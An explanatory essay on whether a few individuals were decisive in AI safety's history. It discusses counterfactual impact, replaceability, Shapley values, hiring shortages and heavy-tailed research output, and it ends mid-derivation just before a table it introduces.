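# Whether a few individuals account for most of AI safety's historical influence

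## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research, policy, funding and advocacy. Much of it aims to reduce AI existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Only a handful of people worked on AI safety in 2000. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in everything else, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The true figure is probably higher, because the count covers only the organisations its author could find. *A genealogy of AI safety* maps about 115 organisations and 17 lines of work.

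Because the field grew from so few people, some observers credit a handful of authors, company founders, donors and government advisers with most of what AI safety has changed in the world. Others think most of these people were replaceable, and that much the same ideas, companies and policies would have come without them, perhaps later or in another form. The disagreement matters for funding, because a funder who believes a few people were decisive will want to find the next ones, while one who doubts it will see less point in the search and may prefer to train many people.

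### People and dates

- 1950–1993: Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, whom the wiki page *History of AI Safety* lists among the early voices, warned that machines might outgrow human control.
- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many prominent researchers say that his writings led them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.
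- 2005: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind, a London company that set out to build general-purpose AI and that Google later bought.
- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller that took the argument about AI existential risk to a wide readership.
- 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI, at first a nonprofit laboratory and later the maker of ChatGPT.
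- 2021: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and gives safety as its purpose.
- 2023 onward: Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models, and other countries followed.
- Donors: Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of the money behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other large early giver.

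### What would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person. Suppose a woman sees smoke coming from a neighbour's kitchen and rings the fire brigade, which saves the house. If nobody else was on the street, her counterfactual influence may be that the house survived, but if a man across the road was about to ring a minute later, it is that the fire burned for one minute less.

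A person is replaceable if, without them, someone else would have done nearly the same thing, nearly as well and nearly as soon. A bus driver is replaceable when the depot keeps a reserve driver on call, but the only vet on an island is not. Replaceability is a matter of degree, since a substitute may start promptly but do the job badly, or do it well but three years late.

If something would have happened without a person's work, only later, that person's influence is acceleration. How much the acceleration matters depends on what happens in the time gained. A safety technique that arrives three years early matters a great deal if dangerous AI appears within those three years, and much less if it does not.

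A distribution is heavy-tailed when a small share of the cases makes up a large share of the total. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later worked on governance at OpenAI, explains the idea by comparing wealth with height. If the tallest person alive joins a hundred people of average height, the average rises by less than a centimetre. If someone with $100 billion joins a hundred people who own $200,000 each, the average jumps to about $990 million, and one person owns nearly all the group's money. In the Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed form, the chance of exceeding a value x is proportional to x^−α for some constant α. Doubling x divides the number of cases above it by 2^α, however large x already is. With height, each further step up reduces the number of people above it by a larger factor than the last, until no one is left.

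Ex post judgements are made after the results are known, while ex ante judgements are based on what people could see beforehand. A gardener can point to the tallest sunflower in September, but could not have picked out its seed from forty similar ones in April.

### Two views of the same history

People who believe a few individuals were decisive start from how small the early field was. When a dozen people work on a subject, each of them settles matters that thousands will later take as given, such as which problems count and which institutions exist. Most AI researchers of the 2000s did not take catastrophic risk seriously, so anyone else in the founders' places would probably have had different aims. Somebody would eventually have built a large AI laboratory, but it was much less certain that this person would worry about the result. Transformer's critical essay *The AI safety movement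 needs normies* describes the field as built on the belief that a small group of very smart people can save the world.

Ben Pace, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, defended a general version of this view in a public discussion with Ngo in 2018. Ngo wrote it up as *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, where a crux is a point on which a disagreement depends. Pace argued that the impact open to small groups has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution. He thought most projects have no useful effect, while a few solve open problems or make coordination easier. He concluded that people should put real effort into high-variance strategies, which usually fail but occasionally succeed enormously. He considered AI policy a poor place either to achieve that kind of success or to learn to think this way.

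Ngo disagreed with all of this to varying degrees. He granted that success had become heavy-tailed but thought that impact often had not, because someone else would have done much the same thing. MySpace would have taken Facebook's place, Yahoo would have taken Google's, and Leibniz developed calculus independently of Newton. Network effects and global markets turn a small difference in quality into a huge difference in earnings, so the winner's fortune is a poor guide to how much worse the runner-up would have been. Ngo also thought that people at the top have less freedom than they seem to. For example, Facebook's executives must keep their users' loyalty and avoid antitrust action, and Wikipedia's founders depend on editors committed to impartiality.

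A commenter on *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* found a weak point in the argument from runners-up. Suppose an app launches with a feature that attracts one kind of user, and comes to rely on those users for its profits. Its owners can no longer drop the feature, and network effects keep out a rival without it. Someone would have built a similar app anyway, but its character depended on who launched first. The discussion produced no convincing real example. Twitter came up because its format could easily have been different, but the case was admitted to be not very persuasive. Still, AI laboratories look like better candidates than most, since their founders chose a purpose, a legal structure and a first set of colleagues before competition narrowed the options.

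Ngo made an exception for existential risk, where he thought a small group was having a large influence, and he admitted that this conflicted with the rest of his view. He tentatively resolved the conflict by drawing on the economist Tyler Cowen's remarks about famous investors, each of whom had one good insight and made a fortune while it held. A person can spot one winning idea and achieve a great deal with it without being exceptional in general. For example, a liking for science fiction may have helped people notice AI risk early, but it would not have helped them much in founding a company.

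Ngo has since moved a long way towards Pace's view. On 30 November 2025, in a comment beneath *My 2025 donations (so far)*, he wrote that he used not to believe in heavy-tailed impact and had attributed the early advocates' foresight to luck. He now thinks they were good as well as lucky, that the best thinkers in the field are still disproportionately those who came early, and that outreach should aim at "the very best people". His reasons are largely personal. He says he overcame some psychological resistance to the idea and watched OpenAI's leadership crisis from close by. His change of mind is therefore one well-placed observer's judgement and adds little new evidence.

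The strongest version of the opposing view points to causes that affected everyone at once: growing computing power, accumulating data, science fiction that had long made rebellious machines familiar, and the fortunes companies stood to earn from software that could do human work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this reasoning to the technology in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that AI agents that fully replace human workers will come because they are so useful, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten them or wait for others to start. Their argument applies to AI safety only if the technology also leads to concern about its risks. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* defends that link, arguing that companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers do not want a black box, and that at least some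 government action might have come anyway, since official statements focus more on deepfakes and jobs than on existential risk.

Several writers hold positions in between. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago rejects total technological determinism and maintains that people can still steer which technologies come first. In *evalu's Shortform* on LessWrong, evalu can easily imagine AI safety arising without Yudkowsky and his circle, but expects that its recruits would have chased whatever spread most easily and panicked too much to think carefully. If that is right, the early figures had more effect on the movement's habits than on whether it existed. Whether they then count as replaceable depends on how much those habits affected the results.

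A more radical objection is that the question has no sensible answer. The essay *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (March 2024) argues that any outcome depends on many people, including those who acted before, those who acted after, and those who shaped the person being praised. It concludes that impact cannot properly be assigned to an individual, and that no one is orders of magnitude more important than everyone else for making the world better. Later the same month, the author stood by most of the essay but no longer put some conclusions so strongly. The premise is right, and it makes credit hard to divide, which is why there are competing formulas for doing so. But the conclusion about individuals does not follow, because an outcome that depends on many people can still change if one of them is missing, as when a relay team loses because one of its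 four runners is absent.

### Three claims inside the question

People who say that a few individuals made AI safety what it is often run together three claims:

1. Influence was concentrated: a few people took most of the actions that shaped the outcome.
2. Those people were irreplaceable: without them the outcome would have been substantially different.
3. They were foreseeable: someone could have picked them out beforehand.

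Concentration is a matter of who did what, while judging whether those people were irreplaceable requires a comparison with a world that nobody has observed. Even concentration is hard to measure. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* makes the case for academics outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. A commenter on the post guessed that people linked to the movement had done about 70% of the field's work, weighted by value.

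Influence can be concentrated even when the other two claims are false. Suppose ten households share a floodgate and draw straws every evening for who sleeps beside it. One night the river rises, and the woman who drew the short straw closes the gate and saves the village. Nearly all the influence was hers, since she alone acted. But any of the other nine would have closed the gate in her place, and because she was chosen by lot, nobody could have named her the day before. Searching for more people with her gifts would waste the village's money, and it would do better to make sure that all ten know how to work the gate.

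If we change the story so that she alone understood the rusted mechanism, she was irreplaceable, and anyone who asked around could have learned that she was. If instead she merely happened to pass an unattended gate at midnight, she was just as irreplaceable, but nobody could have foreseen it.

The influence of an AI company's leader may come largely from the post. Whoever ran the best-funded laboratory in 2020 was going to make weighty decisions. Showing that someone else in the post would have decided differently takes separate evidence, and showing that an observer in 2010 could have identified the eventual leader takes still more. Ngo's recent statements are in tension on this last point. His plan to reach only the very best people depends on someone being able to recognise them, but he has also written that funders struggle to tell who will do good AI safety research, and struggle even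 in hindsight to tell which research was good. Both can hold only if some judges of talent are far better than the usual funder. Ngo does describe several of his donations as bets on his own research taste.

### Influence for better and worse

Nothing so far settles whether a person's influence did good. Pace describes most projects as achieving nothing and a few as achieving a great deal, which leaves out projects that do great harm. Commenters on *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* objected that small, passionate groups have often changed the world for the worse. One gave revolutions as the classic example and added "perhaps also OpenAI".

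Yudkowsky is the standard example of one person with both kinds of influence. Admirers credit him with persuading a generation of researchers to work on safety. Critics blame the same writings and introductions for drawing founders and money into the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Ngo recalls long suspecting that the field had made a grave mistake by helping to create the AGI companies, though he changed little in what he did. A single net score would hide all this, because someone who did ten units of good and nine of harm would score the same as someone who did one unit of good and no harm.

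Whether an influence counts as good or bad also depends on who is judging. Barnett and his co-authors run Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate the whole economy. They would welcome AI progress arriving a year sooner, while someone who fears the result would see that as losing a year of preparation. Replaceability applies to blame as much as to credit. If the AGI companies would have emerged anyway, the early advocates escape most of the blame for them and lose most of the credit for whatever caution those companies show. A defender who calls Yudkowsky irreplaceable for the good effects and replaceable for the bad ones has to explain why the two cases differ.

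### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| Theory of attribution, including rules for sharing credit | Irreplaceability, by fixing what the comparison measures |
| Studies of research output | Concentration |
| Deaths of political leaders and star scientists, which serve as natural experiments when chance decides the timing | Irreplaceability |
| Controlled experiments on luck and on cumulative advantage, the process by which early success brings resources and attention that produce more success | Foreseeability |
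| Records of multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups reach the same result independently | Irreplaceability, and how far influence was only acceleration |
| Historical records of worry about AI before and outside its best-known advocates | Irreplaceability |
| Company founders' letters and sworn testimony | Irreplaceability, and whether the influence did good or harm |
| Records of individual advisers' work in government | Concentration and irreplaceability |
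| Departures of central figures from organisations | Irreplaceability, within the organisation they left |
| Funding data | Concentration, for decisions about money |
| Surveys and the records of talent programmes | Foreseeability |

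## How to calculate what one person changed

To say whether someone was irreplaceable, we need a rule for comparing the world with them to the world without them. Effective altruists worked on such rules from about 2012, mainly to advise people on careers, and their usual example was a surgeon. In *Replaceability*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2012) estimated that a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week from the age of 25 to 70 saves about 4,000 lives. But if she retires at 47, her colleagues cover for her until the hospital hires someone, and the 2,000 patients she would still have treated survive anyway. What she changes depends on how she compares with her replacement. If she would save 4,400 people and the replacement 4,000, her choice of career saves 400. If she would save only 3,600, 400 fewer people survive. Kaufman thought people who direct their own work change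 more than this, such as an academic who chooses to study existential risk.

The surgeon example soon became part of the case for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) imagined a graduate called Sophie who can either work for a charity on $50,000 a year or earn $150,000 and donate two-thirds of it. She would save ten lives a week at the charity, but the next applicant would save nine, so choosing her saves one more. Whoever took the better-paid job in her place would probably donate very little, so nearly all the money she gives is money that charities would not otherwise receive.

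MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could donate enough to pay for two charity workers, that she could fund charities ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she did there would have happened anyway. On those guesses, donating does 40 times as much good as working at the charity (2 × 10 × 2). He applied the same reasoning to harm. If one engineer turned down a job at a petrochemical company, someone else would do the work, so taking the job need not leave anyone worse off.

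### The chain of vacancies

Comparing a person only with their replacement ignores the work the replacement would otherwise have done. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made this point in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). He called it the Iteration Effect, in which one person's choice sets off a chain of replacements. For example, if A and B are the two best candidates for a job and A turns it down, B may take it, and someone else may then do the work B would have done.

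| | A produces | B produces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the job | 100 | 50 (elsewhere) | 150 |
| A turns it down | 40 (elsewhere) | 80 | 120 |

A adds 150 − 120 = 30 by taking the job. Counting only A's output in the job gives 100 but ignores B. Subtracting B's output in the same job gives 20 but ignores what each would do elsewhere.

Even the best candidate can make things worse by taking the job. If A's other work were worth 90 instead of 40, the total would be 170 without A in the job and 150 with A in it. The choice may also affect more than two people. Suppose A's other work is worth 40 again, but when B takes the job, C moves into B's old post. C produces 42 there, instead of 35 in work that nobody else takes over. The total is then 185 with A in the job and 162 without, so A adds 23.

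Nobody can trace a real chain of job displacements for long. Paul Christiano, now known for his research on training AI from human feedback, tried to work out where such a chain ends in a January 2013 post, which EA Forum's *Replaceability* lists as an alternative view. Each newcomer lowers wages slightly and displaces someone, who displaces someone else in another trade. If the labour market uses people fairly efficiently both before and after, the newcomer's effect is roughly that of doing the best-paid extra work open to someone with their skills, whichever job they took. Christiano added that this is complicated by people having different skills and caring about things other than pay. Someone who chooses work for moral reasons slightly changes what the workforce as a whole is willing to do. He said he did not know whether the later steps held.

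In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, the blogger Ben Kuhn disputed the assumption that employers have a fixed number of jobs. He wrote that the trading firm Jane Street hires every qualified person it can find, so anyone who turns it down leaves it with one fewer employee. Christiano replied in the comments that firms become choosier as more people enter finance, because each extra trader is worth less, and less choosy when people leave.

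Economists would express this as the number of extra jobs that appear when one more person enters a trade. In the textbook model it is e_d / (e_s + e_d), where e_d measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to wages and e_s measures how strongly workers' willingness to do the job does. The newcomer lowers the wage a little, so employers hire a few more people and some existing workers leave for other trades. One newcomer creates half a job if both sides respond equally, and three-quarters of a job if employers respond three times as strongly as workers.

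Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan applied the supply-and-demand model to particular careers in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014). He put the figure close to 0 for entering medical school, where the number of places is fixed, below a half for banking and consultancy, and between a half and 1 for charities. He thought the model did not fit highly specialised employers such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, and that the figure for them was close to 1. These are informed guesses, because economists have few measurements for individual industries.

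### The retreat of 2015

In 2015 Todd published 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still believed that people's true impact is smaller than their direct impact appears to be, but nobody knew how much smaller. Even if it is only half, half of a large benefit or harm is still large.

Todd gave several reasons to expect the gap to be modest. Employers often cannot find anyone else at the same salary. In the example above, B would then stay where they are, the total without A would be 90, and A would add 60 by taking the job. If the chance of this were one in two, A would add 45 on average. The best applicant is also often much better than the next, and the displaced applicant is free to do something useful elsewhere. On harmful jobs, he noted that shooting someone is wrong even if a hitman is about to do it, and that harmful work can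 damage a person's character and reputation.

He kept the argument for donating, since very few people give away 30% of their income, but now called it a relatively weak reason for earning to give. He also apologised, fearing that some people had been put off jobs at effective organisations, including his own. In a comment under Kuhn's post, Todd had maintained that 80,000 Hours never told people their direct impact in a harmful career was zero. The 2015 statement concedes that 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested in its early days that direct impact was "typically near zero", and used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs.

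### Credits that do not add up

Another difficulty is that several people's counterfactual credits may not add up to the value they created together. Suppose a company worth 1 unit needs a founder and an investor. It would fail if either were missing, so each has a counterfactual credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2. If a second investor joins when one would have been enough, the company still needs the founder but could lose either investor, so the credits are 1, 0 and 0. These add up to the company's value, but the investors get no credit, even though the company would have failed without both of them. If a second founder also joins when one would have been enough, the company could lose any one of the four people, so all the credits are 0.

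The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced, always divides exactly the total. Imagine people joining one at a time, and credit each with whatever their arrival adds. Then average over every possible order. For n people, with v(S) standing for what a group S can achieve, person i receives

φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum over all n! orders of [v(P with i) − v(P)],

where P is the group that joined before i. For a founder and two interchangeable investors, X and Y, there are six orders. The company comes into existence when it has the founder and at least one investor.

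| Order of joining | Whose arrival adds 1 |
|---|---|
| Founder, X, Y | X |
| Founder, Y, X | Y |
| X, Founder, Y | Founder |
| Y, Founder, X | Founder |
| X, Y, Founder | Founder |
| Y, X, Founder | Founder |

The founder completes the company in four of the six possible joining orders, so the founder's share is 2/3. Each investor completes it in one order, for a share of 1/6. The founder fails to complete it only when joining first, so with n interchangeable investors the founder's share is n/(n+1), which approaches 1 as n grows. But if there are two interchangeable founders and two interchangeable investors, each person's share is 1/4. A founder's large share therefore depends on nobody else being able to found the company, and people dispute whether this is true of the founders of AI laboratories.

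Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that altruists should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15, or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If they choose the joint project, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15 instead of 10, but their combined impact is 15 instead of 20. The Shapley value of the joint project is only 7.5 each, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to fund the separate projects.

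Sempere also applied the Shapley value to harm. If ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release does all the damage, none of the ten makes a counterfactual difference, but the Shapley value gives each a tenth of the blame. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further, calling the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate.

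There are good reasons to dispute using Shapley values to choose between projects. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 into a joint project. Alice can now add 15 by joining him or 10 by working alone, yet her Shapley value is higher if she works alone. Or suppose she can give $5,000 either to a programme that saves three lives, which another donor is 99.9% certain to fund anyway, or to one that saves one life and has no other donor. A simple Shapley calculation credits her with one and a half lives for the first and one for the second, but choosing the first would almost certainly save nobody extra.

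The result also depends on who counts as a separate contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated through a government programme. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. The calculation also needs a value for every possible combination of people. For 20 people, there are more than a million combinations, nearly all of which never existed.

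Counterfactual influence is more useful to someone deciding what to do, because it measures how the outcome depends on their choice. The Shapley value suits a group dividing a prize or blame among people whose roles it already agrees on. Whether a few individuals were irreplaceable in AI safety depends on what would have happened without them, which a large Shapley share doesn't show.

### Early arrival and tipping points

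Someone who makes a discovery sooner should get credit only for the time gained. If a safety method prevents ten serious accidents a year, and another researcher would have found it three years later, the first researcher prevented 30 accidents, whether people use the method for ten years or a hundred. Kuhn raised a similar worry about donations in *Replaceability in altruism* (August 2013). If GiveWell's readers were going to give its top charity all the money it could use within a few years, an extra gift would mostly make that happen sooner, and Kuhn was not sure the speed-up helped much.

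If the method matters only when dangerous AI first appears, and the chance of that is 5% a year, there is about a 14% chance that dangerous AI first appears within the three years gained. Finding the method three years early is then worth about 14% of what finding it would be worth if nobody else would ever have found it.

The same reasoning applies to the field itself, whose full-time workforce grew by roughly 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. Suppose one early advocate's work put the field a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Without that person, it would have had about 785 workers in 2025 instead of 1,100, so the advocate accounts for about 315 of them. That is a large effect for one person, but much smaller than the entire field, which a founder's admirers sometimes imply he or she deserves credit for.

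An early lead is worth far more if it becomes permanent. Suppose a researcher publishes a testing standard worth 10 units a year. Without her, a weaker standard worth 6 would have appeared a year later, and one as good as hers two years after that. If laboratories can switch freely, she adds 10 in the first year and 4 in each of the next two, for a total of 18. If regulators and software come to depend on whichever standard arrives first and nobody can switch, she adds 4 in every later year too, for a total of 126 over 30 years. When switching is impossible, someone who rushes out the weaker standard first does lasting damage. A claim of permanent influence therefore requires evidence that later people could not switch, as well as evidence of who came first.

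Thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose a college opens a class of 20 whenever 20 more qualified people apply. Most applicants change nothing, but one in twenty triggers 20 places, so an applicant who doesn't know the current count should expect to add one place. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan similarly argues that in labour markets, if adding one worker has no visible effect but adding 1,000 does, each worker has on average a thousandth of the total effect.

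Averages are less useful for small groups. Suppose a board of seven needs four votes to dismiss a chief executive. If exactly four members vote in favour, each has a counterfactual credit of 1, because the motion would have failed without that member's vote. A historian who calls one of them decisive could say the same of the other three. If five vote in favour, each has a credit of 0, because the motion would still have passed if any one of them had voted against it.

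### Jobs in AI safety

The supply of replacements for junior researchers looks large. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of recent material on hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the field's full-time workforce a year earlier. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

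*How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) uses a simulation to show that the best applicant can be hard to replace even when many people apply. If ability follows a bell curve, the gap between the best and second-best applicants shrinks as more people apply. If it follows a heavy-tailed distribution (the simulation used a log-normal), the gap can grow, because a larger pool is more likely to contain someone far ahead of the rest. Nobody knows which shape fits AI safety research. Even with the heavy tail, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first two. A fellowship that admits dozens of people may therefore have one member nobody could match, while the last person admitted is almost the same as the first person turned away. Mistakes in selecting applicants narrow the gaps further.

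Senior posts are harder to fill. MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said that too few experienced people can supervise juniors, so organisations hire only people who need little supervision. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found that, of 69 open posts at eight organisations in June 2026, 6% were open to people early in their careers and 46% had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small and leaves out unadvertised jobs. The hiring review also reports shortages of research managers, senior operations staff and grantmakers, of whom there are only a few dozen worldwide. Many general management and support posts attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations.

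A good research manager who turns down one of these posts may therefore leave it empty, and the juniors she would have supervised may not find a place either. If she accepts, her influence lasts until the employer could have found someone else, as *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out, so filling an empty post often makes the work happen sooner. Her previous job also matters. If she leaves another safety organisation, she opens a gap there, while a manager from an ordinary software company brings experience the field did not have.

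Founding an organisation differs from filling a vacancy because no employer has other candidates to choose from. If the founder does nothing, probably either nobody starts the organisation or someone starts a different one later. Kuhn put starting new things first on his list of work where altruists are hard to replace, because it takes more initiative than donating and proven charities can attract money from outsiders. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, whose author had just started one, said that existing organisations were growing too slowly to employ all the available talent.

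*AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025) argues that good founders multiply other people's work. Its author is a founder and declares this conflict of interest. A commenter replied that founders must make very hard judgements without mentors, often without clear signs of whether they are right, and that those who get them wrong will probably end up with a mediocre organisation.

A new organisation also takes people and money from other work. If it produces work worth 500, and its staff and funds would have produced work worth 450 elsewhere, its founder has added 50. If they would have produced 550 elsewhere, the founder has subtracted 50. To measure this for a real organisation, we would need to know what its first employees and donors would otherwise have done. The hiring review found no systematic data even on whether AI safety is short of founders.

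## How unequally research output is distributed

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of individual chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n², a pattern now called Lotka's law. For every 100 authors who publish only one paper, about 25 publish two, 11 publish three and one publishes ten. About 61% of authors publish only once.

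Some recent counts are even more unequal. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) covers 1,712 manuscripts whose authors made substantial use of AI in mathematical research. More than 95% of the 2,764 authors appear on only one or two manuscripts, compared with the 76% predicted by Lotka's law. The most active author appears on 20. The short study period probably explains part of the gap, since few people had time to finish a third paper.

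### Power laws and lognormal distributions

In a Pareto distribution, or power law, each doubling of an output threshold divides the number of people above it by the same factor. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, and each doubling divides the number by a larger factor than the last. If the natural logarithm of output has a standard deviation, σ, of 1, about 24% of people produce more than twice the median, 8% produce more than four times, 1.9% produce more than eight times and 0.3% produce more than sixteen times. Going from twice to four times the median divides the number by about three, and going from eight to sixteen times divides it by nearly seven.

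Lognormal distributions tend to arise when many independent factors multiply. The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that publishing a paper takes eight abilities, such as thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). *How much does performance differ between people?*, a 2021 review of the evidence by Daniel and Todd, calls this explanation speculative.

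The type of curve often matters less than its spread. In a Pareto distribution (a power law) with α = 3, the top 1% produce 4.6% of the total. In a lognormal with σ = 2, they produce 37%, even though the power law has a mathematically heavier tail. In a lognormal with σ = 0.1, which is hard to tell from a bell curve, they produce 1.3%. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, Todd's summary of the review, warns that many papers fail to separate power laws from lognormals properly. It recommends instead asking what share the top 1% or 10% produce.

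### Measuring performance at work

In 2012 the management researchers Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis challenged the usual assumption that performance at work follows a bell curve. They examined 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found heavy tails overall. *Cumulative Advantage* (Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2016) recounts a 2014 reply that performance is normally distributed. The reply came from Beck, Beatty and Sackett, who defined it as how people behave at work and did not dispute the uneven results that O'Boyle and Aguinis had measured. Both claims can be true, since two sales agents may work about equally well while one sells several times as much.

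Aguinis and colleagues assembled 229 datasets covering about 625,000 people. Output was more likely to follow a power law where people had autonomy and complex work, and where past success made further success easier. It was less likely to do so where something capped output. AI safety research seems to fit the first description better than the second.

A year later, some of the same researchers gave power laws a smaller role. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared seven types of curve on 229 samples. In 75% of the samples, the curve that likely fit best had an exponential tail, which eventually falls faster than a power law or a lognormal. In a plain exponential distribution, the top 1% produce only 5.6% of the total. Joo and colleagues also tried to infer causes from the curves. They attributed exponential tails to some people steadily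 adding more output than others, and lognormals to success leading to more success. That inference is risky because quite different processes can produce the same shape.

Daniel and Todd's review shows how much the answer varies with the measure and with the people included:

| Quantity | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity in companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator | not given | over 80% |
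| Citations to papers in *Nature*, divided among coauthors, for scientists with roughly above-average totals | 51% | 26% |
| World income, 2005 | 60% | 21% |
| Citations over a long career in physics | 34% | 7.2% |
| Papers over a long career in physics | 24% | 4.0% |

The review also reports that the top 1% of cooks and similar workers produce 3.7% of output, which would make cooking nearly as unequal as publishing physics papers. That figure is about double what it should be. Elsewhere, the review puts the standard deviation of output in these jobs at 32% of the average, and in a bell curve with that spread, the top 1% produce just under 2%. The gap between ordinary work and research is therefore wider than the review suggests.

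### When scientists publish their best work

Most physicists publish their most-cited paper within the first twenty years of their career. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this reflects an early peak in ability. They followed 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years and scored each paper by its citations after ten years. They then shuffled the scores among each person's papers, keeping the publication dates fixed. Across the group, the distribution of when physicists published their highest-scoring paper stayed the same.

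A scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, so it is most likely to appear when the scientist is publishing most. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

The rule does not make scientists interchangeable. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which everyone draws papers from the same pool and differs only in how many they write. It could not reproduce the link between a scientist's best paper and the quality of the rest. They then added a personal factor:

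citations to a paper = Q × p

Here p is the paper's luck, which comes from the same distribution for everyone, and Q is a number that stays roughly constant through a scientist's career. The variance is 0.93 for the logarithm of p and 0.21 for the logarithm of Q, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation between single papers (0.93 out of 1.14). Over 50 papers, the variance of a person's average luck falls to about 0.02, so Q accounts for most of the differences between scientists' averages. A long record is therefore much better evidence of a scientist's Q than one great paper. With 100 papers each, a scientist with Q = 10 can expect a best paper with about 250 citations, and one with Q = 1.2 can expect about 30. Doubling the number of papers adds more than 50 citations to the first scientist's best paper and seven to the second's.

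Sinatra and colleagues could estimate Q to within about 10% from 20 papers. They used those papers to forecast each scientist's h-index, the largest number h for which the scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. For 71% of scientists, the later value fell within two standard deviations of the forecast. Q also identified Nobel laureates better than total citations did. But Daniel and Todd note that estimating Q from the first six years of a career takes sixteen years, because each paper needs ten years to collect its citations. Most people now working in AI safety entered the field after 2022, so few have a record that long.

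It is also unclear what Q measures. Sinatra and colleagues accept that it may partly reflect a scientist's education, employer or field, and their sample leaves out everyone who quit early. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that talent may not be needed to explain the pattern, since similar results could arise if scientists cited random papers and copied some of the references in them. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that the random-impact rule and the Q model also fit other creative careers, which makes the pattern more credible but doesn't establish its cause.

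### From concentration to prediction

A funder has to choose people before knowing what they will produce, and expected output may be distributed very differently from actual output. In a lottery, for example, winnings are extremely unequal, but expected winnings are only as unequal as the number of tickets people hold.

For lognormal output, a short formula connects the two. Write a person's output as Y = e^(μ + σZ), where Z follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Let X be a predictor on the same scale, such as a test score, that correlates with Z at ρ. If X and Z are jointly normal, then

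Z = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) ε

where ε is everything the predictor misses. Averaging over ε gives the expected output of a person who scores x:

E[Y | X = x] = e^(μ + ρσx + (1 − ρ²)σ²/2)

The population's average output is e^(μ + σ²/2), and someone who scores x can expect to produce e^(ρσx − ρ²σ²/2) times that average.

Now suppose the funder takes the top fraction p by score, meaning everyone above a cutoff z. If Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z, then 1 − Φ(z) = p. To find what these people produce, multiply e^(ρσx − ρ²σ²/2) by the height of the bell curve at x and add up the results from z upwards. The product is the same bell curve shifted to the right by ρσ, so the chosen group's share of total output is

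1 − Φ(z − ρσ)

For the top 1%, z is 2.33. The last column of the table below assumes perfect foresight (ρ = 1), which gives the same share as picking people after their output is known. The first row uses the spread that fits career citations in Sinatra and colleagues' sample.

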